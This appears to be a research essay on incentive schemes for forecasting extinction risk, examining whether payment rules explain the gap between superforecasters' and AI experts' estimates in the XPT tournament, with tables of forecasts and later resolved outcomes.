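Traders have little reason to explain their evidence to each other, which matters when the dispute is about arguments. Sempere tried to fix both this and the beauty-contest problem. His Amplified Oracle, which he considers a more elegant alternative to reciprocal scoring, builds on another of his rules, Beat the House. Beat the House makes three small changes to logarithmic scoring so that forecasters gain by collaborating and the organisers can share out a fixed sum. He also proposes a more speculative rule, Amplify a Bayesian. He describes all three rules as fairly experimental.

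### Paying for nearer events

Organisers can also pay for forecasts of possible warning signs of extinction whose outcomes will be known within a few years. Karger and colleagues suggest choosing a cluster of signs that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with each other, so that each adds new information. Organisers can score these forecasts with ordinary proper scoring rules, but they would still have to work out what the warning signs imply about extinction.

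For this they propose conditional trees, which split a distant event into a chain of earlier ones. A good first event in the chain, A, should change people's estimates of the final outcome, X, and bring those estimates closer together. They measure this with an evidence ratio:

|mean p(X given A) − mean p(X given not A)| / (ε + average standard deviation within the two branches).

Both means are taken across forecasters, and ε is a small number that stops the ratio from becoming infinite when everyone agrees.

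Their 2022 example begins with the question of whether an AI system will score above 70% on APPS, a set of programming problems, by 2030. It ends with whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe, a broader category than extinction, by 2070.

| AI passes 70% on APPS by 2030? | World economy grows more than 15% a year by 2045? | Chance of reaching this branch | Chance of AI catastrophe by 2070 |
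|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (50%) | Yes (45%) | 22.5% | 20% |
| Yes (50%) | No (55%) | 27.5% | 8% |
| No (50%) | Yes (10%) | 5% | 5% |
| No (50%) | No (90%) | 45% | 1% |

Multiplying along the branches gives a 13.4% chance of catastrophe if AI passes the test, 1.4% if it doesn't, and 7.4% overall. If forecasters' estimates had a standard deviation of 6 percentage points in the first case and 2 in the second, the evidence ratio would be 12/4, or 3. Karger and colleagues contrast this tree with one that starts with the Red Sox winning the 2030 World Series. Its estimates are the same whether or not the team wins, so the ratio is zero.

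The ratio ignores how likely A is. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would change almost everyone's estimate of nuclear extinction, but Karger and colleagues put its chance below 0.001%, so asking about it would almost never be informative. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea are far more likely but barely change the long-run risk. Karger and colleagues want teams to look for questions between these extremes. Multiplying the difference between the branches by the probability of each branch would make the formula account for how likely A is. For the APPS question, the average change in the overall estimate is 6 percentage points.

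Dividing by the standard deviation also penalises questions that matter to only one camp. If A would greatly change the worried forecasters' estimates but not the sceptics', the spread within each branch stays large and the ratio stays low. Such a question might still show which camp had the better theory.

The larger problem is that the last step of a tree still can't be scored. Organisers can pay for the forecast that AI has a 50% chance of passing the test, but not for the estimate that passing it leads to catastrophe 13.4% of the time, which is the number that separates worried forecasters from sceptics. Someone could forecast AI progress very well and still have no financial reason to think hard about that last step.

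The institute that ran the XPT planned to get around this by having people who disagree about existential risk choose the questions. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* describes asking them to settle in advance which short-range questions would change their minds, so that each side commits to a change of view before it knows the answer. In the institute's later project with worried and sceptical forecasters, however, even the best question of this kind was expected to close very little of the gap between the two groups.

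Choice-matching, a method that Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues published in 2019, uses a near-term question to reward honest answers to a long-term one. The organisers group forecasters by their answer to the uncheckable question. Each person's pay depends partly on their own score on a checkable question and partly on their group's average score. Lehmann illustrates it with a forecaster who doubts both that fusion will supply much power in 2100 and that a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. If she claims to expect a lot of fusion power in 2100, the organisers put her in a group that she thinks will do badly on the 2030 question, so she expects to earn less by lying.

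For this to work on extinction questions, forecasters would have to believe that people who share their view of 2100 are also better at predicting 2030. They have little reason to believe this, because short-run accuracy and long-term estimates were almost unrelated in the XPT. A forecaster who knew this would expect every group to score about the same and would have nothing to gain from joining the one that shares their view.

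Choosing the checkable question is difficult even on subjects easier than extinction. Zawojska and Krawczyk (2022) asked people in Warsaw what they would pay for new solar panels, and matched the answers with real donations to reforestation. The method works only if people think that others who want solar panels also want forests. In the survey, 54% thought so, but as many as 25% thought the opposite.

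### Asking a later panel

A panel of experts can settle a question that no event will settle in time. The Forecasting Research Institute used this approach in 2026 for a question about AGI whose answer depends on what a panel later agrees. For extinction, the organisers could promise to ask a panel in 2030 for the probability of extinction by 2100, and to pay today's forecasters for coming close to the panel's median.

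A later panel will have seen more evidence than any of today's forecasters. If forecasters expect the panel to be honest and well informed, their best prediction of its answer is close to their own current estimate.

But the panel can only meet if humanity survives until 2030, and its members will know that it has. A forecaster who puts the risk by 2100 at 10%, with 1 percentage point of it before 2030, should expect a panel that agrees with them to say 9.1%, which is only slightly lower. If they put the total at 25%, with 20 points before 2030, they should expect the panel to say about 6%. Paying forecasters only if humanity survives therefore still lowers their forecasts, especially for those who think the danger is close. Organisers can correct for this by asking separately for the risk before 2030, but they can't pay anyone for that answer without bringing back the original problem.

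Someone also has to choose the panel, and a forecaster who knows that the members will mostly be AI-safety researchers, or mostly superforecasters, can predict their median from published surveys. The organisers could draw the members at random from a list that both camps accept, but forecasters would then be predicting the average opinion of the people on it.

### Paying a flat fee and asking

Lehmann can't yet recommend these mechanisms for use in science, policy or business, because the evidence that they work is sparse and weak. He mainly blames their complexity. People can't respond to incentives they don't understand, and most researchers just promise participants that honesty pays instead of explaining how. Many also spoil the incentives by giving bonuses only to top scorers. He remarks at least six times that the participants in a study did barely better than random guessing, which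 leaves little accuracy for any scheme to improve.

He thinks the right comparison is with paying people a fixed amount and asking them what they think, as organisers would otherwise do. Researchers call this introspection, and he says it mostly works fine. Baillon and colleagues (2022) paid some survey respondents a flat fee and others according to the truth serum, assuring the second group that honesty would pay. The two groups' answers about health, well-being and language skills didn't differ. When the researchers selected one answer in advance, the flat-fee group was slightly more likely to leave it unchanged, which suggests they took a little less care.

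Burdea and Woon (2022) similarly put more weight on whether a method makes people think and how hard it is to understand than on whether it prevents dishonest answers.

The best evidence against a flat fee comes from an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) on peer betting, a relative of the Bayesian market. Participants guessed which of two boxes of coloured marbles was the true one, and could draw marbles from it as evidence by doing an extra unpaid task for each draw. The researchers explained the payments in full and gave no hint that honesty was best. People betting on the actual answer did the most extra tasks, followed by people betting on each other's answers, then people paid a flat fee. Those who did more tasks guessed better.

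Extinction forecasting takes more effort than drawing marbles, so a flat fee may be a greater disadvantage there. But extra effort helped in the experiment because each marble was evidence about which box was right. Peer payment for extinction forecasts could just as easily lead people to spend the extra hours reading what other forecasters have said.

Lehmann raises the possibility that payment can also discourage people who already care about the answer. Karger and colleagues think rewards undermine people's own motivation only in narrow conditions, such as when payment suggests that the task is unpleasant or immoral. They argue that rewards that honour achievement can strengthen that motivation.

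The XPT paid something close to a flat fee for estimates of extinction by 2100, because nobody could pay for their accuracy. Organisers could make this explicit and pay forecasters for related work, such as reading the other side's best arguments and passing a test on them. The payment wouldn't depend on the probability, so forecasters would have no financial reason to raise or lower it. But it also wouldn't reward careful thought about the probability, since someone could pass the test and then enter the first number that comes to mind.

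## How much of the gap between superforecasters and AI experts can incentives explain?

The XPT's organisers offered all participants the same kinds of payment, so nobody can compare superforecasters who had a reason to distort their forecasts with superforecasters who had none. But each incentive should produce a particular pattern in the forecasts, and the tournament included enough questions to look for these patterns. The table gives the median AI forecasts that Hadshar reports for superforecasters and experts, and the ratio of the experts' median to the superforecasters'.

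| Risk from AI | Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Extinction | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' | 200 | 37 | 7.9 |

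In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger says the organisers put part of their grant in escrow to pay bonuses for accurate forecasts in 2024 and 2030. For 2050 and 2100, they paid only for guesses about other people's answers.

### Catastrophe against extinction

If paying only survivors caused the gap, the two groups would disagree about extinction but roughly agree about catastrophe, which most forecasters would live through.

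For 2100, the AI experts' median forecast is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction, so the ratio is only 1.4 times as large for extinction. On a logarithmic scale, about five sixths of the extinction gap is already present for catastrophe (ln 5.6 / ln 7.9 ≈ 5/6). An incentive that affects only extinction forecasts could therefore explain at most about one sixth of the extinction gap.

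The problem also affects the catastrophe questions to some extent, because they include extinction. The experts' medians suggest that a quarter of AI catastrophes would cause extinction. Suppose a superforecaster privately agreed with the experts, but valued a reward at nothing after extinction and at 90% of normal after a smaller catastrophe. In a catastrophe, the reward would keep an average of 0.75 × 0.9, or about 68%, of its value. The discount formula would then turn a belief of 12% into a report of 8.4%, which is still four times the superforecasters' actual median.

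The small extra gap on extinction can also be explained without incentives. In Hadshar's summary of the XPT teams' written rationales, one of the main arguments for low forecasts is that killing everyone would be difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would gain little by hunting them down.

The earlier dates look better for the incentive explanation at first.

| | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
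|---|---|---|---|
| Gap on catastrophe | 35 | 6.8 | 5.6 |
| Extra factor on extinction | 5.7 | 5.4 | 1.4 |
| Share of the extinction gap already there on catastrophe (log scale) | 67% | 53% | 84% |
| Could participants earn money for their own forecast? | Yes | No | No |

For 2050, barely half of the gap on extinction also appears on catastrophe. But the extra factor on extinction doesn't match the payment rules. If it arose because only survivors can be paid, it should have shrunk between the 2030 and 2050 questions, where payments for people's own forecasts stopped. It hardly changed, then fell sharply between the 2050 and 2100 questions, where the payment rules stayed the same.

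The median superforecaster on catastrophe may not be the same person as the median superforecaster on extinction, so the ratio of the two medians may not describe anyone's views. The experts' medians also rest on very few people. With 29 answers, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the ninth-lowest answer to the ninth-highest. If the experts' extinction median had been 2% instead of 3%, the gap on extinction would have been smaller than the gap on catastrophe. If it had been 5%, only two thirds of the extinction gap would have appeared on catastrophe.

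The result for AI is also cleaner than the XPT's totals for all risks, where less than half of the extinction gap also appears in the catastrophe forecasts. In those totals, an artifact of scoring forecasts only if people survive could explain more of the gap. The comparison doesn't test for incentives that don't depend on anyone dying, such as a superforecaster's wish to seem level-headed, which is a reason to lower both forecasts.

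### Nuclear war, pandemics and AI

The organisers paid for nuclear and AI forecasts in the same way. In its announcement of the results, the Forecasting Research Institute says the groups were furthest apart on AI, in percentage points, and closest on nuclear war. If the payments caused the disagreement, it is odd that they caused so much more of it on AI than on nuclear war.

But any gap between two tiny numbers looks small in percentage points. The experts' median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, according to a reader commenting on the announcement, and the superforecasters' was 0.074%. The experts' figure is 7.4 times the superforecasters', close to the ratio of 7.9 for AI. Someone who discounts rewards after extinction would multiply their odds of extinction by the same number whatever the cause, so a single discount factor of about 0.13 would roughly reproduce both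 gaps. For extinction, comparing topics therefore doesn't count against the incentive explanation, and may even favour it a little.

But the same pattern would appear if superforecasters simply thought humanity was hard to wipe out by any means. Karger leans toward a similar explanation for why people who worried about one risk tended to worry about the others. He thinks participants may have differed in how fragile they believed the world to be, but says the data can't separate that from general optimism or pessimism.

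Pandemics are a better test of the incentive explanation, because the XPT asked about pathogens that kill more than 1% of the population. About 99% of forecasters could survive such an event and collect their money. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), an economic analysis of whether faster science is worth its dangers, converts the answers into an average annual risk.

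| Pathogen killing more than 1% of people | Group | 2023–2030 | 2030–2050 | After 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetically engineered | Superforecasters | 0.04% | 0.06% | 0.05% |
| Genetically engineered | Biosecurity experts | 0.18% | 0.35% | 0.05% |
| Not engineered | Superforecasters | 0.07% | 0.06% | 0.04% |
| Not engineered | Biosecurity experts | 0.14% | 0.21% | 0.07% |

Biosecurity experts put the annual risk from engineered pathogens at 4.5 times the superforecasters' estimate until 2030 and nearly six times from 2030 to 2050, after which the two groups agree. A forecaster's chance of surviving to collect payment is about the same for engineered and natural pathogens, so that chance can't explain why the experts worried so much more about engineered ones. These figures are rough because only 14 biosecurity experts answered, and the analysis treats the changes over time as weak evidence.

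Forecasts about pathogens can't be used to compare catastrophe with extinction the way forecasts about AI can. The institute left engineered pathogens out of its main questions on those outcomes because its funders were concerned about spreading dangerous information. It asked about them instead in a single survey after the tournament.

### Questions that somebody has scored

Some of the XPT's AI questions have now resolved, and their rewards gave forecasters no reason to answer lower than they believed. Forecasters could expect to be paid whether or not an AI did well on a mathematics test, for example, because they would survive either outcome. If superforecasters gave low numbers on AI extinction only because of the rewards, their answers on these questions should resemble the experts'.

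Incentives don't explain the gap between superforecasters and AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group assigned in 2022 to what later happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
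| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The superforecasters gave the lower probability on every line. They seem to have sincerely expected slower AI progress, which is a reason to think AI less likely to kill everyone by a given date.

The XPT asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, a question that is still open. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Money can't explain this ninefold gap, because everyone would still be alive to collect after a "yes". If AI can cause extinction by 2030 only once such a system exists, the ninefold gap accounts for about two fifths of the 200-fold gap on extinction by 2030, on a logarithmic scale.

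It explains less of the gap for 2100, because most participants in both groups expected such systems by then. The tournament's original report, which Scott Alexander quotes on Astral Codex Ten, found little or no difference between the groups' forecasts of how well AI would do on the same three benchmarks in 2030. Both findings can be right, because forecasters may expect the same scores by 2030 and still disagree about the chance of very fast progress before then. Progress did turn out to be very fast.

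The experts were not better forecasters in general. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. They also expected direct air capture to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts expected faster technological change than superforecasters did on both AI and climate, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate. Superforecasters seem to expect less change in general, not only on questions about extinction.

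### Accuracy and estimates of risk

Superforecasters may have that expectation because of earlier rewards. Most dramatic events that a tournament asks about don't happen, so years of prizes for accuracy could have promoted people who habitually answer "probably not". They would then give low numbers on extinction even when nobody was paying for that answer. Such a habit can improve scores. On the resolved questions, a simple rule that predicts no change beat the typical individual participant, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

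If accuracy prizes select for low estimates, the XPT's most accurate participants should have given the lowest estimates of extinction. The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and found no consistent pattern of this kind.

This is a weak test of the idea. Superforecasters had already earned their title before the XPT began, so any selection would show in who was in the group, not in who did best during the tournament. Accuracy also varied little, with a gap of only 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups, which wasn't statistically significant. Nobody has shown that paying for accuracy favours people who give low estimates of extinction risk, but the XPT can't rule it out.

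There is clearer evidence that the rewards for guessing other people's forecasts affected estimates, since the best guessers gave lower ones. For AI extinction by 2100, Hadshar gives a median of 0.088% for the top fifth of guessers among superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% for the top fifth among AI experts (five people).

A pull toward consensus can't fully explain the five experts' answers. If thinking hard about everyone else's answer had drawn their own toward it, their answers on extinction would be between the two groups' medians of 0.38% and 3%, but both of their figures are below that range. Five experts are very few to go on, though, and on catastrophe their median of 3% is between the two groups' medians.

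### Alexander's three replies

When the XPT's results came out, Alexander gave three reasons for not blaming them on incentives.

He pointed out that most of the money rewarded other things, such as persuasive arguments, guesses about other people's forecasts, and forecasts of intermediate steps like a small pandemic or a limited nuclear exchange. This is his best reply, and he could have put it more strongly, because Karger describes the participants' own long-run forecasts, the ones behind the 0.38% and the 3%, as "unincentivised". But the reply deals only with money. Alexander's readers also worried about praise and trophies, and the organisers could not control whom the participants wanted to impress.

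Alexander also described the tournament as mostly asking people with good records for their honest impressions, and said that at some point one has to trust them. That is reasonable, but critics doubt that those impressions can be trusted. Even people who are generally honest can carry over habits from contests in which low forecasts usually scored best.

Some evidence for his view comes from questions that had no right answer to reward. In surveys before and after the tournament, participants divided imaginary resources among the risks. Superforecasters gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of 100 new researchers. When dividing $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on these risks, they put nuclear war first and AI second in the survey after the tournament. These choices fit their stated probabilities. They thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was about twice as likely as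 an AI catastrophe, at 4% against 2.13%, and extinction from AI about five times as likely as extinction from nuclear war. But someone who had privately divided every risk by eight would rank them in the same order, so the choices support only the order of the estimates, not their size.

His last argument was that nobody would bother to adjust an answer for such a tiny gain. This argument is very strong for 2030, the only date for which money could have distorted people's own forecasts of extinction. A superforecaster who agreed with the experts' 0.02% but reported zero would have gained 0.0004 cents on a $100 stake under the Brier rule. For 2100 the possible gain was larger, at about 9 cents, but nobody had promised to pay it.

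The incentive argument assumes that forecasters deliberately adjust their answers to gain rewards. But a forecaster who has learned to see talk of the end of the world as a sign of poor judgment may enter a low number without thinking about rewards.

### What would rescue the incentive explanation

An equal discount in both groups would leave the ratio between their odds unchanged, so incentives can explain the gap only if superforecasters responded to the same rewards much more strongly than the AI experts did. If superforecasters privately agreed with the experts, they must have reported odds about 12% as high as the odds they believed.

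Incentives could explain some of the gap, because superforecasters have spent years competing on scores, and they and AI experts care about the opinions of different people. But some forecasters in the COVID-19 study admitted to shading their forecasts by about 15%, far less than the gap. That figure is only a rough guide, because those forecasters were trying to match another team rather than to look sensible about extinction.

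A survey that the institute ran after the XPT makes a large, constant discount hard to believe. Participants estimated the risk of extinction on the assumption that certain kinds of AI would exist by 2070. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or a transformation just as profound. It defined transformative AI as AI that made the world economy more than 15% larger in a year than in any earlier year.

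| Probability of extinction | 78 superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, in the tournament (same superforecasters, 21 experts) | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 (23 experts) | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 (23 experts) | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 (23 experts) | 1% | 3% | 3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 (23 experts) | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

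The gap shrinks from almost ninefold to less than twofold when forecasters are given another century to consider and can assume that powerful AI will arrive. A habit of discounting extinction would not narrow the gap like this. If superforecasters still reported 12% of their true odds, their 3% in the last row would mean they privately believed about 20%, four times the experts' figure.

Perhaps superforecasters felt free to be honest in the survey because nobody would score it. If so, their answers are their real views, and the experts' estimate for 2100 is still six times theirs even if AGI arrives by 2070. The survey did not define extinction in detail, and the answers are heavily rounded. But incentives explain little of the gap on either reading.

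The pattern fits what Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, saw during the debates. In an account that Alexander quotes, McCluskey wrote that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over whether AI would have a big impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become.

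Part of the incentive explanation might survive if it applies to the experts instead, as the peer-reviewed paper by Karger and colleagues suggests. If distant feedback made the strongest believers in AI risk bolder, the experts' estimates would be higher on unscorable questions than on checkable ones. But the gap between the medians is narrowest for 2100, when feedback is furthest away, and widest for 2030. At least when measured as a ratio, this is the opposite of what the theory predicts, though the theory may still describe a few people with very high estimates.

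### Nobody seems to have varied the payments

Randomly assigning superforecasters and AI experts to different payment schemes, then asking them about extinction, would test directly how much of the gap incentives explain. No published study seems to have done this. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned participants to different schemes in their first study of reciprocal scoring, but the participants were members of the public answering questions that resolved within weeks.

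Later work with the same kinds of people doesn't show how much of the gap incentives explain. In May 2023, after the tournament and its persuasion prizes were over, the institute went back to a few XPT forecasters, and most did not want to change their answers. They may have meant those answers or just wanted to look consistent. In the institute's later project with 22 people, all the worried participants were domain experts and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. But the institute had chosen them because they disagreed, so the size of the gap between them isn't evidence about the effect of pay.

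An experiment would not need many superforecasters. Organisers could take a group the size of the XPT's 88, pay half of them a flat fee, and promise the other half a bonus for accuracy if humanity survives. If incentives explained the whole gap, the flat-fee half would give odds of extinction about eight times as high as the bonus half's, and 44 people in each half would probably be enough to detect that difference. Finding enough experts would be harder, since splitting 29 people leaves 14 or 15 in each half.
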